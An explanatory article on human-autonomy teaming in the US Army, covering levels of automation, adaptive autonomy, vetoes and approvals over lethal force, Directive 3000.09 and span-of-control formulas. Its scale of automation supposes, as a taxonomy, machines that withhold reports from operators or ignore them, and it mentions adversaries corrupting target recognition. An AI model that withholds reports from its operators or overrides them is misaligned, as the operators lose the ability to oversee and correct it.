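# Human-autonomy teaming in military units and the case for human involvement in AI research and development

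## What human-autonomy teaming is and why armies want it

Human-autonomy teaming means people and autonomous systems working interdependently towards a shared goal, each with its own role. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions within limits that people set. In armies, the people are mostly soldiers in small units and staffs, and the systems range from driverless vehicles and drones to software that searches video for targets. Research on these teams draws on robotics, human-factors research (the study of how people perform with their equipment) and several decades of work on all-human teams. The US Army has run a research programme under the name since at least 2020, and in October 2026 it reorganised one of its commands around autonomous systems.

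A human-autonomy team might consist of seven soldiers in one armoured control vehicle, two robotic vehicles and a small drone. Two soldiers drive the control vehicle and work its gun. Two more operate a robotic vehicle some way ahead on the left, another two operate the one on the right, and the seventh commands. The drone flies in front of them all. No one operates it full-time, but the commander tells it where to look. The team is advancing to find an enemy whose position it doesn't know, which soldiers call a movement to contact.

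The crew is imaginary, but its seating and two robotic vehicles come from *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), in which Huang, Cooke and colleagues worked out for the Army Research Laboratory what the members of such a crew would have to tell each other. They had no such vehicles to observe, so they reasoned from military literature and interviews with two majors. The drone is a plausible addition, since the laboratory gave a similar formation an aircraft and small launched drones in a 2026 simulation study that Military Times reported.

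### Teams, tools and remote control

Huang and colleagues define a human-autonomy team as people and intelligent agents that "act interdependently to achieve team-level goals". The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map without forming a team with any of them. Several people who separately report to and take orders from one officer aren't a team either. For a machine to count as a member, it and the other members must depend on each other's work, and it needs some freedom in how it does its part. For example, if a robotic vehicle on the left meets a ditch and picks its own way round, the crew on the right has to watch different ground, and someone has to tell the vehicle where to rejoin.

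In teleoperation, an operator steers the vehicle using its cameras and initiates every movement, so the vehicle has no freedom to choose its own actions. In supervisory control, the operator sets the goal, monitors progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. Teaming becomes possible somewhere between the two, once the vehicle chooses some of its own actions.

Autonomy is harder to distinguish from ordinary automation. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) distinguishes them by adaptation. Traditional automation follows pre-programmed rules and handles unforeseen situations badly, while an autonomous system can learn and reason about them. The National Academies committee instead asks whom a system is autonomous from, and for which tasks. By that standard, a spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions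 has high autonomy for that one function, even if a fixed rule triggers it. A system can therefore meet the committee's test without being adaptive. For example, a robotic vehicle that halts whenever its radio link drops acts without its operator but still follows a fixed rule. The crew in the example needs a vehicle with some independence and some ability to adapt, because one that can only halt will be stationary for much of the battle.

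Crewed-uncrewed teaming is a narrower term for pairing vehicles that have people aboard with vehicles that don't. It doesn't specify which decisions people make and which the machines make. For example, the US Eighth Army plans to let attack helicopter pilots directly control the sensors of uncrewed aircraft, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026), but this could be plain remote control from a cockpit. The term also excludes software that has no vehicle, so the Atlantic Council (2023) uses "human-machine teaming" to cover people working with either semi-autonomous machines or AI agents that have no physical form.

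Army researchers call robots "embodied" agents and software "embedded" ones. Four driverless vehicles, demonstrated to about two dozen visitors on a firing range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, are an example of robots. An operator gave them a search mission, and the lead vehicle drove up a hill, detected a possible target halfway up and stopped for orders. The vehicles moved, detected and tracked by themselves, but a person had to approve the simulated shot. OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* relays this account from the Army's own article. Aided target recognition is an example of software. It picks out possible targets, including camouflaged ones, in drone imagery, and an Army centre has adapted it with feedback from an operational unit, as ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes.

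The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the word "team" in 2021, arguing that a designer who promises a teammate may mislead users about what the machine can deliver, and that a word like "supertool" makes it clearer that people stay in control. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the word, partly because more capable machines need more coordination, and research on teams is largely about coordination. It also denied that members of a team must be equals, since armies have long worked with animals without treating them as equivalent to soldiers. Both sides want a human in charge and disagree mostly about what the word will lead soldiers to expect. This matters in practice because a soldier who expects a colleague may check the machine's work less than one who expects a tool.

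### Conditions at the tactical edge

All of this depends on team members being able to reach each other. They often can't at the tactical edge, where small units fight with unreliable communications, limited computing power and little time.

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, radio jamming in Ukraine is continuous and interference with navigation is pervasive, but some part of the spectrum always stays usable. The link between the control vehicle and its left-hand robot will therefore probably fail intermittently rather than permanently. During an outage, the operators can't tell whether the robot is stuck, destroyed or carrying on with its task. Even a working link may have little capacity. At Fort Knox, each detection reached the operator as a cropped picture, which takes up much less of a radio channel than live video but also shows much less of what surrounds the target.

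Software agents face a similar shortage, because a squad without a connection can't use a large model in a distant data centre. The program has to run on whatever computer the vehicle or drone can carry and power. ExecutiveGov reported that in August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory showed target detection and tracking that works without the internet. Power is also scarce. After trials of supply robots in Hawaii in November 2026, officers quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* said that batteries are hard to ship across the Pacific and to keep working in Arctic cold. Some of the soldiers preferred engines that burn military fuel, despite the noise.

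Tired people miss things, and much of a soldier's work is exhausting. An officer at the Hawaii trials noted that moving one casualty can take four other people. Any design that depends on an alert operator to catch the machine's mistakes therefore becomes less reliable as the day goes on.

The enemy also studies the team and changes its own methods. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory*, a set of Army Research Laboratory slides (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023), distinguishes two results of an attack on a unit's decision-making. In the milder one, the unit stops making decisions. In the worse one, it keeps making them, but the enemy steers them towards a bad position. Jamming the drone's camera would stop the example crew's decisions. If the enemy instead taught the drone to overlook a certain kind of decoy or camouflage, it would steer the crew's decisions without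 giving anyone in the vehicle a reason to worry.

Machine learning copes especially badly with an enemy that adapts. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers strive to make AI a Soldiers’ trusted ally* (2020), Amar Marathe, then manager of the Army's teaming programme, said that AI systems "tend to fall apart" when their environment changes. AI has improved a great deal since, and that statement is too strong for current systems, but the concern remains. In the laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), Marathe's successor, Brandon Perelman, still described continually refining the software to counter adversaries' adaptations as part of the programme's job.

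### The military reasons

Armies give three main reasons for wanting such teams in spite of these conditions.

The most intuitive reason is that a machine can meet the enemy before soldiers do. In a September 2026 analysis summarised by Military Times, retired US Army colonel Dave Rowland and retired command sergeant major Brian Hester envision autonomous systems moving ahead of crewed formations to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. Clearing minefields under fire is another obvious use, and in July 2026 the Army picked four companies to build prototypes for it. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, half of the casualties in Ukraine occur behind the front lines, where long-range weapons strike supply routes. A robot that carries ammunition forward or a wounded soldier back may therefore save as many lives as one that scouts.

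Armies also want to cover more ground with fewer people. Troops in Ukraine spread out to survive, with a squad holding 70 to 200 metres and a brigade about 15 to 30 kilometres. Lane and Rexwinkle expect the number of soldiers per system to fall from four, in an Abrams tank, to less than one in the next generation of combat vehicles, and to keep falling. The example crew still has seven people for three vehicles and a drone, or 1.75 per system. To get below one, the Army would have to shrink the crew, add machines, or count pieces of software as systems, as the slides do.

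The remaining reason is speed. *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (2024), a paper that the Army Research Laboratory sponsored, assumes that commanders will have ever less time to decide, in situations that are hard even to define. The National Academies also list faster data processing and automated mission planning among the benefits the military hopes to get from its investment in AI. But the laboratory acknowledged in its 2020 account that faster processing also speeds up the battle and produces more complicated situations to think about. If both sides automate, each will use some of the time it gains to keep up with the other.

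Of these reasons, manpower and speed are the main ones for teaming, as opposed to robots in general. Remote control already takes the soldier out of the vehicle that meets the enemy, as Ukraine's ground robots show. Rowland and Hester note that these robots do useful work in supply and casualty evacuation, even though most have limited autonomy or none. But a remotely driven vehicle still needs a driver, and it can't act faster than the driver can think. Saving manpower and time both require the machine to make some of the choices, and someone then has to know what it will choose.

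### From a robotics alliance to four research aims

The Army's research on these problems goes back to the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, which it formed in 2009 with companies such as General Dynamics and universities such as Carnegie Mellon and MIT. The alliance worked on uncrewed ground vehicles ranging from man-portable to combat vehicle size. Its slogan, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots*, was "from tools to teammates". Stuart Young, who managed the alliance, said in the U.S. Army's *Army advances robotics research* that earlier robots had worked with measurements alone, while the newer ones had begun to use concepts that people also use. He argued that without shared concepts, people find it hard to predict what a robot will do.

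The alliance ended with an event in October 2019, and the laboratory's Human-Autonomy Teaming programme took up its work. Ellis (2021), in *Army, ASU publish human-autonomy communication tips*, illustrates the goal with a soldier who tells a load-carrying robot to take the gear up the hill and wait an hour, without touching a remote control. The programme also expanded the research from how one soldier talks to one robot to how mixed teams of soldiers and robots communicate, including a team whose robot has just left to join another platoon.

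Schaefer, Perelman and colleagues (2021), including Marathe, set out four aims for the programme in *Human-Autonomy Teaming for the Tactical Edge*, a book chapter whose subtitle refers to the importance of humans in AI research and development. The illustrations from the example crew are invented.

1. Enabling soldiers to predict AI. The operators of the left-hand vehicle should be able to tell, before it reaches the ditch, which way it will go.
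2. Quantifying soldier understanding for AI, which means measuring what soldiers know and how they are coping in a form that software can use. If the gunner has missed the drone's warning, the system needs some way to register that.
3. Soldier-guided AI adaptation. When the robotic vehicle keeps choosing routes along a skyline, the crew should be able to correct it in the field without sending for a programmer.
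4. Characterising soldier-AI performance. A good crew with good robots can still make a bad team, so somebody has to measure them together.

By October 2023 Lane and Rexwinkle were presenting a revised list of aims. It kept soldier-guided adaptation and the assessment of teams, but replaced the two aims about mutual understanding with dividing tasks across the team and learning between missions. An Army Research Laboratory fellowship notice still listed the original four aims in August 2024. In 2025 Perelman described the programme's product as a toolkit for planning a mission, carrying it out and reviewing it afterwards, so that soldiers can see when and why a machine departed from the plan.

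### How far fielding had come by late 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to increase the Pentagon's stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions and is requesting roughly $50 billion towards it, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026). On 30 September 2026 he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command for the whole military. The next day the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to create its own, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, or FASCOM. Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that his memo also directs the Army to give priority to fielding autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats, obstacle-clearing systems and reconnaissance systems by fiscal 2028. The memo also tells the Army to add drone and robotics specialists to all units that could use them.

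FASCOM is largely the Futures and Concepts Command under a new name. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, made the change on 13 October. Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army’s FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* lists the organisations whose work it will consolidate under a three-star general. They include the parent of the Army Research Laboratory, so the teaming research is now organisationally close to the people who will test the machines. The Army will run the tests in its corps, which are its largest field formations. I Corps gets an autonomous artillery battery and a boat company, III Corps an armoured reconnaissance company, V Corps a company for breaching obstacles, and XVIII Airborne Corps aerial surveillance and lift companies.

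At the same time, the Army closed the 600-strong experimental drone battalion it had set up in Europe less than a year earlier. A bipartisan group of lawmakers asked how the Army would keep learning from Ukraine without such a battalion. Major General Christopher Norrie answered that Ukraine and Russia concentrate drones in dedicated forces, while the US Army prefers to spread both the drones and the learning across all its units (Military Times, *LaNeve to industry*, 2026).

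The machines are mostly prototypes. In August 2025 the Army paid three companies a total of about $15.5 million to fit commercial self-driving software to infantry vehicles for soldiers to try (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). At the Hawaii trials soldiers tested ground robots from six companies, and evaluators found that some lacked the mobility for the terrain and others were too top-heavy to stay upright. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*, Brigadier General Gibbs says units still run their uncrewed systems one-to-one, with no network or common control connecting them. He blames the Army's practice of writing requirements for one specific platform at a time: "What's missing in all of that is the integration rules."

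## How tasks and authority are divided between soldier and machine

Integration rules like those Gibbs wants would let a unit connect its machines, but someone would still have to decide what each machine may do without human approval. Engineers usually describe this division of authority with a scale of automation levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Messages travel slowly and poorly through water, so an operator on a ship can't steer every movement, and the vehicle has to do some things by itself.

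The table paraphrases the 2000 version of the scale by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The right-hand column is an invented illustration in which the example crew's left-hand robotic vehicle comes to a ditch.

| Level | What the machine does | The vehicle at the ditch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator finds a way round |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen shows every passable route |
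| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen highlights the northern route |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the operator approves | The vehicle goes north after the operator presses a key |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The vehicle goes north in ten seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The vehicle goes north and reports it |
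| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | The vehicle goes north and reports it if the operator asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to | The vehicle goes north and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator | The vehicle goes north whatever the operator orders |

The scale measures several things at once. From level 2 to level 4, the machine does more of the thinking, while levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Across levels 7 to 9, the vehicle drives the same route, and only the operator's knowledge of it changes. The National Academies committee also complained that people have misread the levels as a contest between human and AI control, although the operator was always in charge in Sheridan's supervisory control.

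### One task, several levels

A single level of automation for a whole vehicle isn't very informative, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting) and allowed each stage its own level.

Suppose the example crew's commander marks a wood on the map and tells the drone to search it. The drone picks its own flight path and camera angles and reports what it has covered, so it gathers information at about level 7. Its software finds a shape under some netting and offers two identifications, an armoured vehicle or a farm trailer. That is analysis at about level 3. The planning software then recommends sending the left-hand vehicle to a low rise for a second look, which is choosing at level 4, because the commander can still do something else. Once she agrees, the vehicle drives there by itself and reports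 when it arrives, so it acts at level 7. If the shape turns out to be an enemy vehicle, the crew faces a new choice with a different level. The robot that drove itself to the rise at level 7 might be able to fire only at level 5, with a soldier's approval, as at Fort Knox. (The numbers for the first two stages are loose, because the ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting.)

Under the 2000 paper's model, designers should choose the levels by first considering how automation affects the operator, including workload, situation awareness and loss of skill. They should then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. In *Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) draw the usual conclusion from this model, which is that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, while choosing an action with serious consequences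 usually needs human oversight.

That conclusion is sensible, but it makes the early stages look safer to automate than they are, because the person deciding can only choose among the things those stages pass on. If the drone's software labels the shape a trailer and drops it from the display, the commander still has full authority to decide but doesn't know there is a decision to make.

### Changing the division during a mission

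The simplest arrangement is fixed allocation, in which designers decide once which jobs go to people and which to machines. The psychologist Paul Fitts made the classic list for this in 1951, giving people the work that needs judgement and improvisation and machines the work that needs speed and repetition. A fixed division works as long as the mission resembles the one its designers imagined, but it fails when, for example, a soldier steering a vehicle is wounded and the vehicle has no authority to steer itself.

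Adjustable autonomy lets the operator change the machine's level of autonomy during the mission. Barnes and colleagues describe one way to do this with "plays", prepared routines that an operator calls when needed. In one play, for example, the left-hand vehicle might move to cover and watch the road while the right-hand one advances, so that one command replaces a dozen. But calling a play is itself a task, and an operator who most needs to hand work over may be too busy to do it, or may forget afterwards which play is still running.

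In adaptive autonomy, the system changes its own level of autonomy. The software monitors the surroundings or the operator's mental state for a trigger, takes over some functions during an overload or emergency, and returns them when conditions are normal. According to Barnes and colleagues, the operator keeps control through a "contract" made before the mission, which sets whose decision takes precedence and when. But the contract can cover only triggers that someone anticipated, and the software can misread them. For example, it may mistake a gunner who is sitting still to aim for one who is overwhelmed. Returning control is also risky, because the operator may have lost track of what the vehicle was doing. And if the vehicles take over whenever the crew comes under fire, an enemy who learns this can trigger the change with a few shots.

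Barnes and colleagues favour having people and software share decisions in real time under agreed rules. A vehicle may swerve to avoid a collision without a soldier's approval, and a soldier may take back control at once to stop it firing on friendly troops. In other cases the software detects an object and a person judges whether it matters. Sharing decisions this way removes some of the worst failures but gives the crew more rules to remember. NASA researchers cited by the National Academies leaned towards operator control. One of their three tenets for human-autonomy teams is that the operator should direct any change in who does what.

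In *Systemic Oversimplification Limits the Potential for Human-AI Partnership*, Metcalfe and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole approach, arguing that people picture the relationship between humans and AI too simply. What either can do depends on how certain the information is, how complex the task is and how much time there is to respond, and all of these keep changing. Lane and Rexwinkle, citing the paper, contrast the usual question, "Who gets what job?", with treating soldiers and autonomy as having a relationship that evolves. A table of levels drawn up in advance could not capture how the example crew's relationship with the left-hand vehicle might change. In the first week, the crew might approve every detour. After two months, it knows that the vehicle handles ditches well and mud badly, and it approves only the muddy detours. Then a software update changes how the vehicle handles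 mud, and the crew's knowledge is out of date.

I think the objection is right about design but only partly right about operations, because the crew still has to know who is steering at any given moment. Lane and Rexwinkle accept this, since one of the four research aims in the same slides is software that keeps reassigning tasks across a team as the mission, the surroundings and the team's condition change. They also want to depend less on AI experts to redesign the plays. So someone still has to decide who gets what job, but soldiers have to be able to revisit that decision during and after the mission.

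### Teammate or tool

How much authority a machine should have depends partly on what soldiers think it is. Shneiderman objected that the word "team" misleads users about what a machine can do. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had argued in 2007 that robots lack a sense of self and the mental models that human teammates have of each other. They thought designers should build on the differences between people and robots instead of putting robots in human roles.

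The National Academies committee, which cites both, replies that a teammate needn't resemble a person. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside the rescuers without needing to search the way a person does. The committee values the team metaphor for the idea of mutual support, in which members notice when another is struggling and help. Barnes and colleagues go further and value the metaphor because it implies a "personal relationship" between the person and the software. But they insist that the software always remains subordinate, as a soldier is to a commander.

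Designers will build the machine differently depending on whether they think of it as a teammate or a tool. If they think of it as a teammate, they will let the left-hand vehicle interrupt the gunner when it detects something he has missed, and let it cover the right-hand vehicle's ground if that one breaks down. If they think of it as a tool, they will make it wait for a command and show its state on a plain panel, without a name or a conversational voice. An army can test a tool by itself but has to test a teammate with its crew.

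Most of the committee's case holds despite Shneiderman's objection, because one vehicle can cover for another without being presented as a friend. The "personal relationship" is harder to defend because it is the part of the metaphor most likely to make soldiers expect abilities that the machine doesn't have.

The committee's report proposes a measure that could help to settle this, though it was meant for a broader purpose. The "over-promise rate" is the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what its users expect. In an invented example, two crews use identical vehicles in 40 situations each, but their officers introduce the vehicle to one crew as a teammate and to the other as a tool. If the first crew expects help that it doesn't get in 12 situations and the second in 4, the rates are 30% and 10%, and the word alone has caused the difference. This result would support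 Shneiderman, while equal rates would suggest that the label matters less than he fears.

### Three forms of authority over force

A wrong expectation about how a machine will use its gun can kill the wrong people, whereas one about how it will handle a ditch means a few minutes' delay. A person can keep authority over an armed machine in three main ways.

A soldier can approve each strike, which corresponds to level 5. The case for requiring approval rests on responsibility as well as accuracy. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that deciding what matters most, and whether to use force at all, depends on context that a machine can't weigh reliably, and that a commander has to answer for the result. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, two fighter pilots lose contact with headquarters on the way to a target. They check fuel, threats and the risk to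 bystanders, then decide to go on and release their missiles. Even here, the human decision ends at release, and the missiles then refine their own aim.

However, approval is slow and requires a working link between the soldier and the weapon. It can also become a formality, since operators sometimes accept wrong advice from the machine.

Alternatively, the machine can act unless a supervisor stops it, as at level 6. This suits defence against fast attacks. Barnes and colleagues give the example of missile defence, where an operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which it fires automatically. The supervisor doesn't have to approve every shot but can still catch an obvious mistake.

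The standard objection is that a veto is useless when there is no time to use it. In Sheridan and Verplank's original level 6, the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop it, whereas the 2000 version allows only a restricted time. Suppose an attack drone comes into view ten seconds before it would hit the control vehicle. The software takes six seconds to establish that the drone isn't one of the crew's own, and the gun takes two to turn and fire. That leaves the gunner two seconds to notice the alert, understand it and object. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that meaningful control requires time to engage with the system and change its behaviour. It also requires freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, an adequate understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. The gunner in this example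 lacks the time and probably the understanding.

Requiring approval wouldn't give the soldier any more time, only change what happens if he does nothing. If the gun needs his approval, it won't fire and the drone may kill the crew, whereas if he only has a veto, it will fire and may hit a friendly aircraft. When time is this short, designers are choosing which mistake they would rather make, and the better choice depends on the task. A veto makes more sense for defending an armoured vehicle, since few harmless objects fly straight at one, than for attacking targets in a wood, where there might be plenty of harmless people.

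The remaining option is for a commander to decide in advance where the weapon may operate, for how long and against what kind of target, and for the machine to make the individual choices within those limits. Supporters can argue that this lets people make decisions when they have time to think, and that it works even when communications are jammed. It also more accurately describes many systems with a nominal veto, including the gunner's. But circumstances can change after the commander has decided. If a bus full of civilians drives into the area an hour later, the limits may still permit an attack that the commander would have forbidden. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, contrasts the unpredictability of autonomous weapons with the distinct trajectory of a bullet. The objection gets stronger as the area and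 the time grow, so tight limits answer part of it.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy allows all three. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

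The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no minimum number of seconds or approvals. The Congressional Research Service, quoted by the National Academies, explained that the phrase means broad human involvement in how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, and doesn't require real-time control. Someone who worked on the 2023 update wrote in War on the Rocks that it is a myth that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop for tactical uses of force.

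A department official nevertheless says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The drafter's account fits the text better, because the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets.

Other requirements are more concrete. The Department of Defense summary requires that weapons be shown to work under realistic conditions. Weapons must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The 2012 rules that Barnes and colleagues quote call for controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off. They also forbid semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets if they lose their communications link.

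Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The reviewers consider whether the design allows appropriate human judgement, whether testing has shown that the weapon works, and whether the plans for training and legal compliance are adequate. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

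Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend a crewed vehicle or a base against sudden attacks. The example crew's anti-drone gun would therefore probably be exempt, even though the crew has only two seconds to use its veto. A robotic vehicle ordered to hunt armoured vehicles in a valley for two hours would need the review.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declines to discuss the review of any particular weapon. There is some evidence about the department's wider rules for responsible AI, which the directive requires weapons to follow. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's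 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey suggests that written requirements may not reach the engineers, though it covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage.

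### Whether the rules are changing

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public report of a new version. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force, although the department could have issued a revision without announcing it.

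It did that with its targeting doctrine in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used above, humans would move from approving actions towards vetoing them. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present.

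The revision will also have to define what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that hits them. Software that never fires can still determine which decisions a soldier gets to make. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a draft that would write a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. If Congress passes it, a defense secretary could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting the directive, but the word "appropriate" would be as open to interpretation as before.

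International rules are further off. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026. The countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.

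## How many machines one soldier can supervise, and what happens when the link fails

Rules that call for human judgement depend on somebody having time to judge. An operator may have plenty of time with one vehicle to watch, but with six may not look at a given vehicle for several minutes. Span of control is the number of machines one operator can supervise without performance falling below what the mission needs. Covering more ground with fewer people depends on raising that number, because a robot that keeps two soldiers busy full-time frees neither of them for other work.

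### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers call their estimate of how many machines one person can supervise "fan-out". *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, sets out an early version that needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long an operator then needs to get it working acceptably again, most of which is spent thinking rather than pressing buttons.

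Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a robotic vehicle drives well for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. Once the operator has helped the first vehicle, she has 90 seconds before it needs her again. In that time she can help three others for 30 seconds each, and she gets back to the first just as its 90 seconds run out. So she can supervise four vehicles, the three that fit into the gap plus the one she started with:

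fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4

A designer can raise fan-out, the number of machines one soldier can supervise, by making each machine run longer alone or by shortening each interaction, but the two can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works unaided for a long time. Its operator would spend so long writing the orders that she would be worse off than before. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, the time it can work unattended, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. An army that chose robots by fan-out alone could therefore end up with very slow ones.

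Neglect time depends on the terrain and the operators as well as the machine. It falls as obstacles get denser and when operators distrust the robot and step in early. A figure measured on an open range with a crew that trusts the robot will therefore be too high for a distrustful crew in a wood.

### Why combat lowers the number

The estimate of four assumes that the vehicles need help in turn. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, worked out what happens when they don't. A person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two vehicles get stuck together, one has to wait. A vehicle also waits if its operator hasn't noticed that it needs her. Both kinds of waiting go into the formula alongside the interaction time:

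fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If three of the hypothetical vehicles come under fire at the same moment, the first gets help at once, the second waits 30 seconds and the third waits 60. The average wait is 30 seconds, so the estimate becomes 90 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 2.5, and the operator can supervise two vehicles instead of four. The average also understates the delay for the third vehicle, which spends a full minute under fire without help.

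Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulation in which each operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft followed preplanned routes. The operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened and gave the orders to arm and fire. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice a problem. Even when the aircraft were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the predicted capacity fell by 36%.

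Those percentages come from one 2008 simulation and don't transfer to current vehicles, but their cause probably does, because it lies in human attention. More automation doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Four of the invented vehicles would keep the operator busy for all 120 seconds of every cycle, and three would keep her busy for 90 seconds, or 75%. Since that is still above 70%, two is again the most she can supervise comfortably, even if no vehicle ever waits.

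The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent, and military ones often aren't. At an exercise in California in July 2026, soldiers launched one drone to spot a target and a second to destroy it, according to DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026). The spotter matters most while the other drone is attacking, so an operator flying both can't neglect either. (Some of the systems at the exercise did both jobs with one drone, which avoids the problem.)

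One remedy is for the machines to coordinate with each other and interrupt the operator less. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, complained in Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* that helicopter cockpits are filling up with tablets and data feeds. He wants drones that share what they detect and manoeuvre around a threat without consulting the cockpit about every sighting. He wants them to work like the crew of the scout helicopter that used to fly ahead of him, which "was not calling me every two seconds". In the formula's terms, Baker is asking for a longer neglect time and fewer interruptions. He says the Army has already tested such behaviour.

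### What trials with real vehicles found

The Army's ground trials began with far fewer robots per soldier. Roque's *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* reported that at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020, soldiers in two control vehicles based on the Bradley operated four robots built on M113 personnel carriers. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's combat vehicle effort, called the experiment 100 percent successful because the Army had learned from it, a standard that is easy to meet.

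In AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, soldiers said that the shared map, which showed the crews where they and their robots were, worked very well. But the soldiers driving the robots could not tell when one was bogging down in sand or tilting towards a rollover, as they could when driving a Humvee. They also wanted to hear what noise a robot was making at an observation post, in case the enemy could hear it too. These are failures of situation awareness, which caused the most waiting in the simulation with four aircraft. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) assessed the same crews' performance and trust during live firing.

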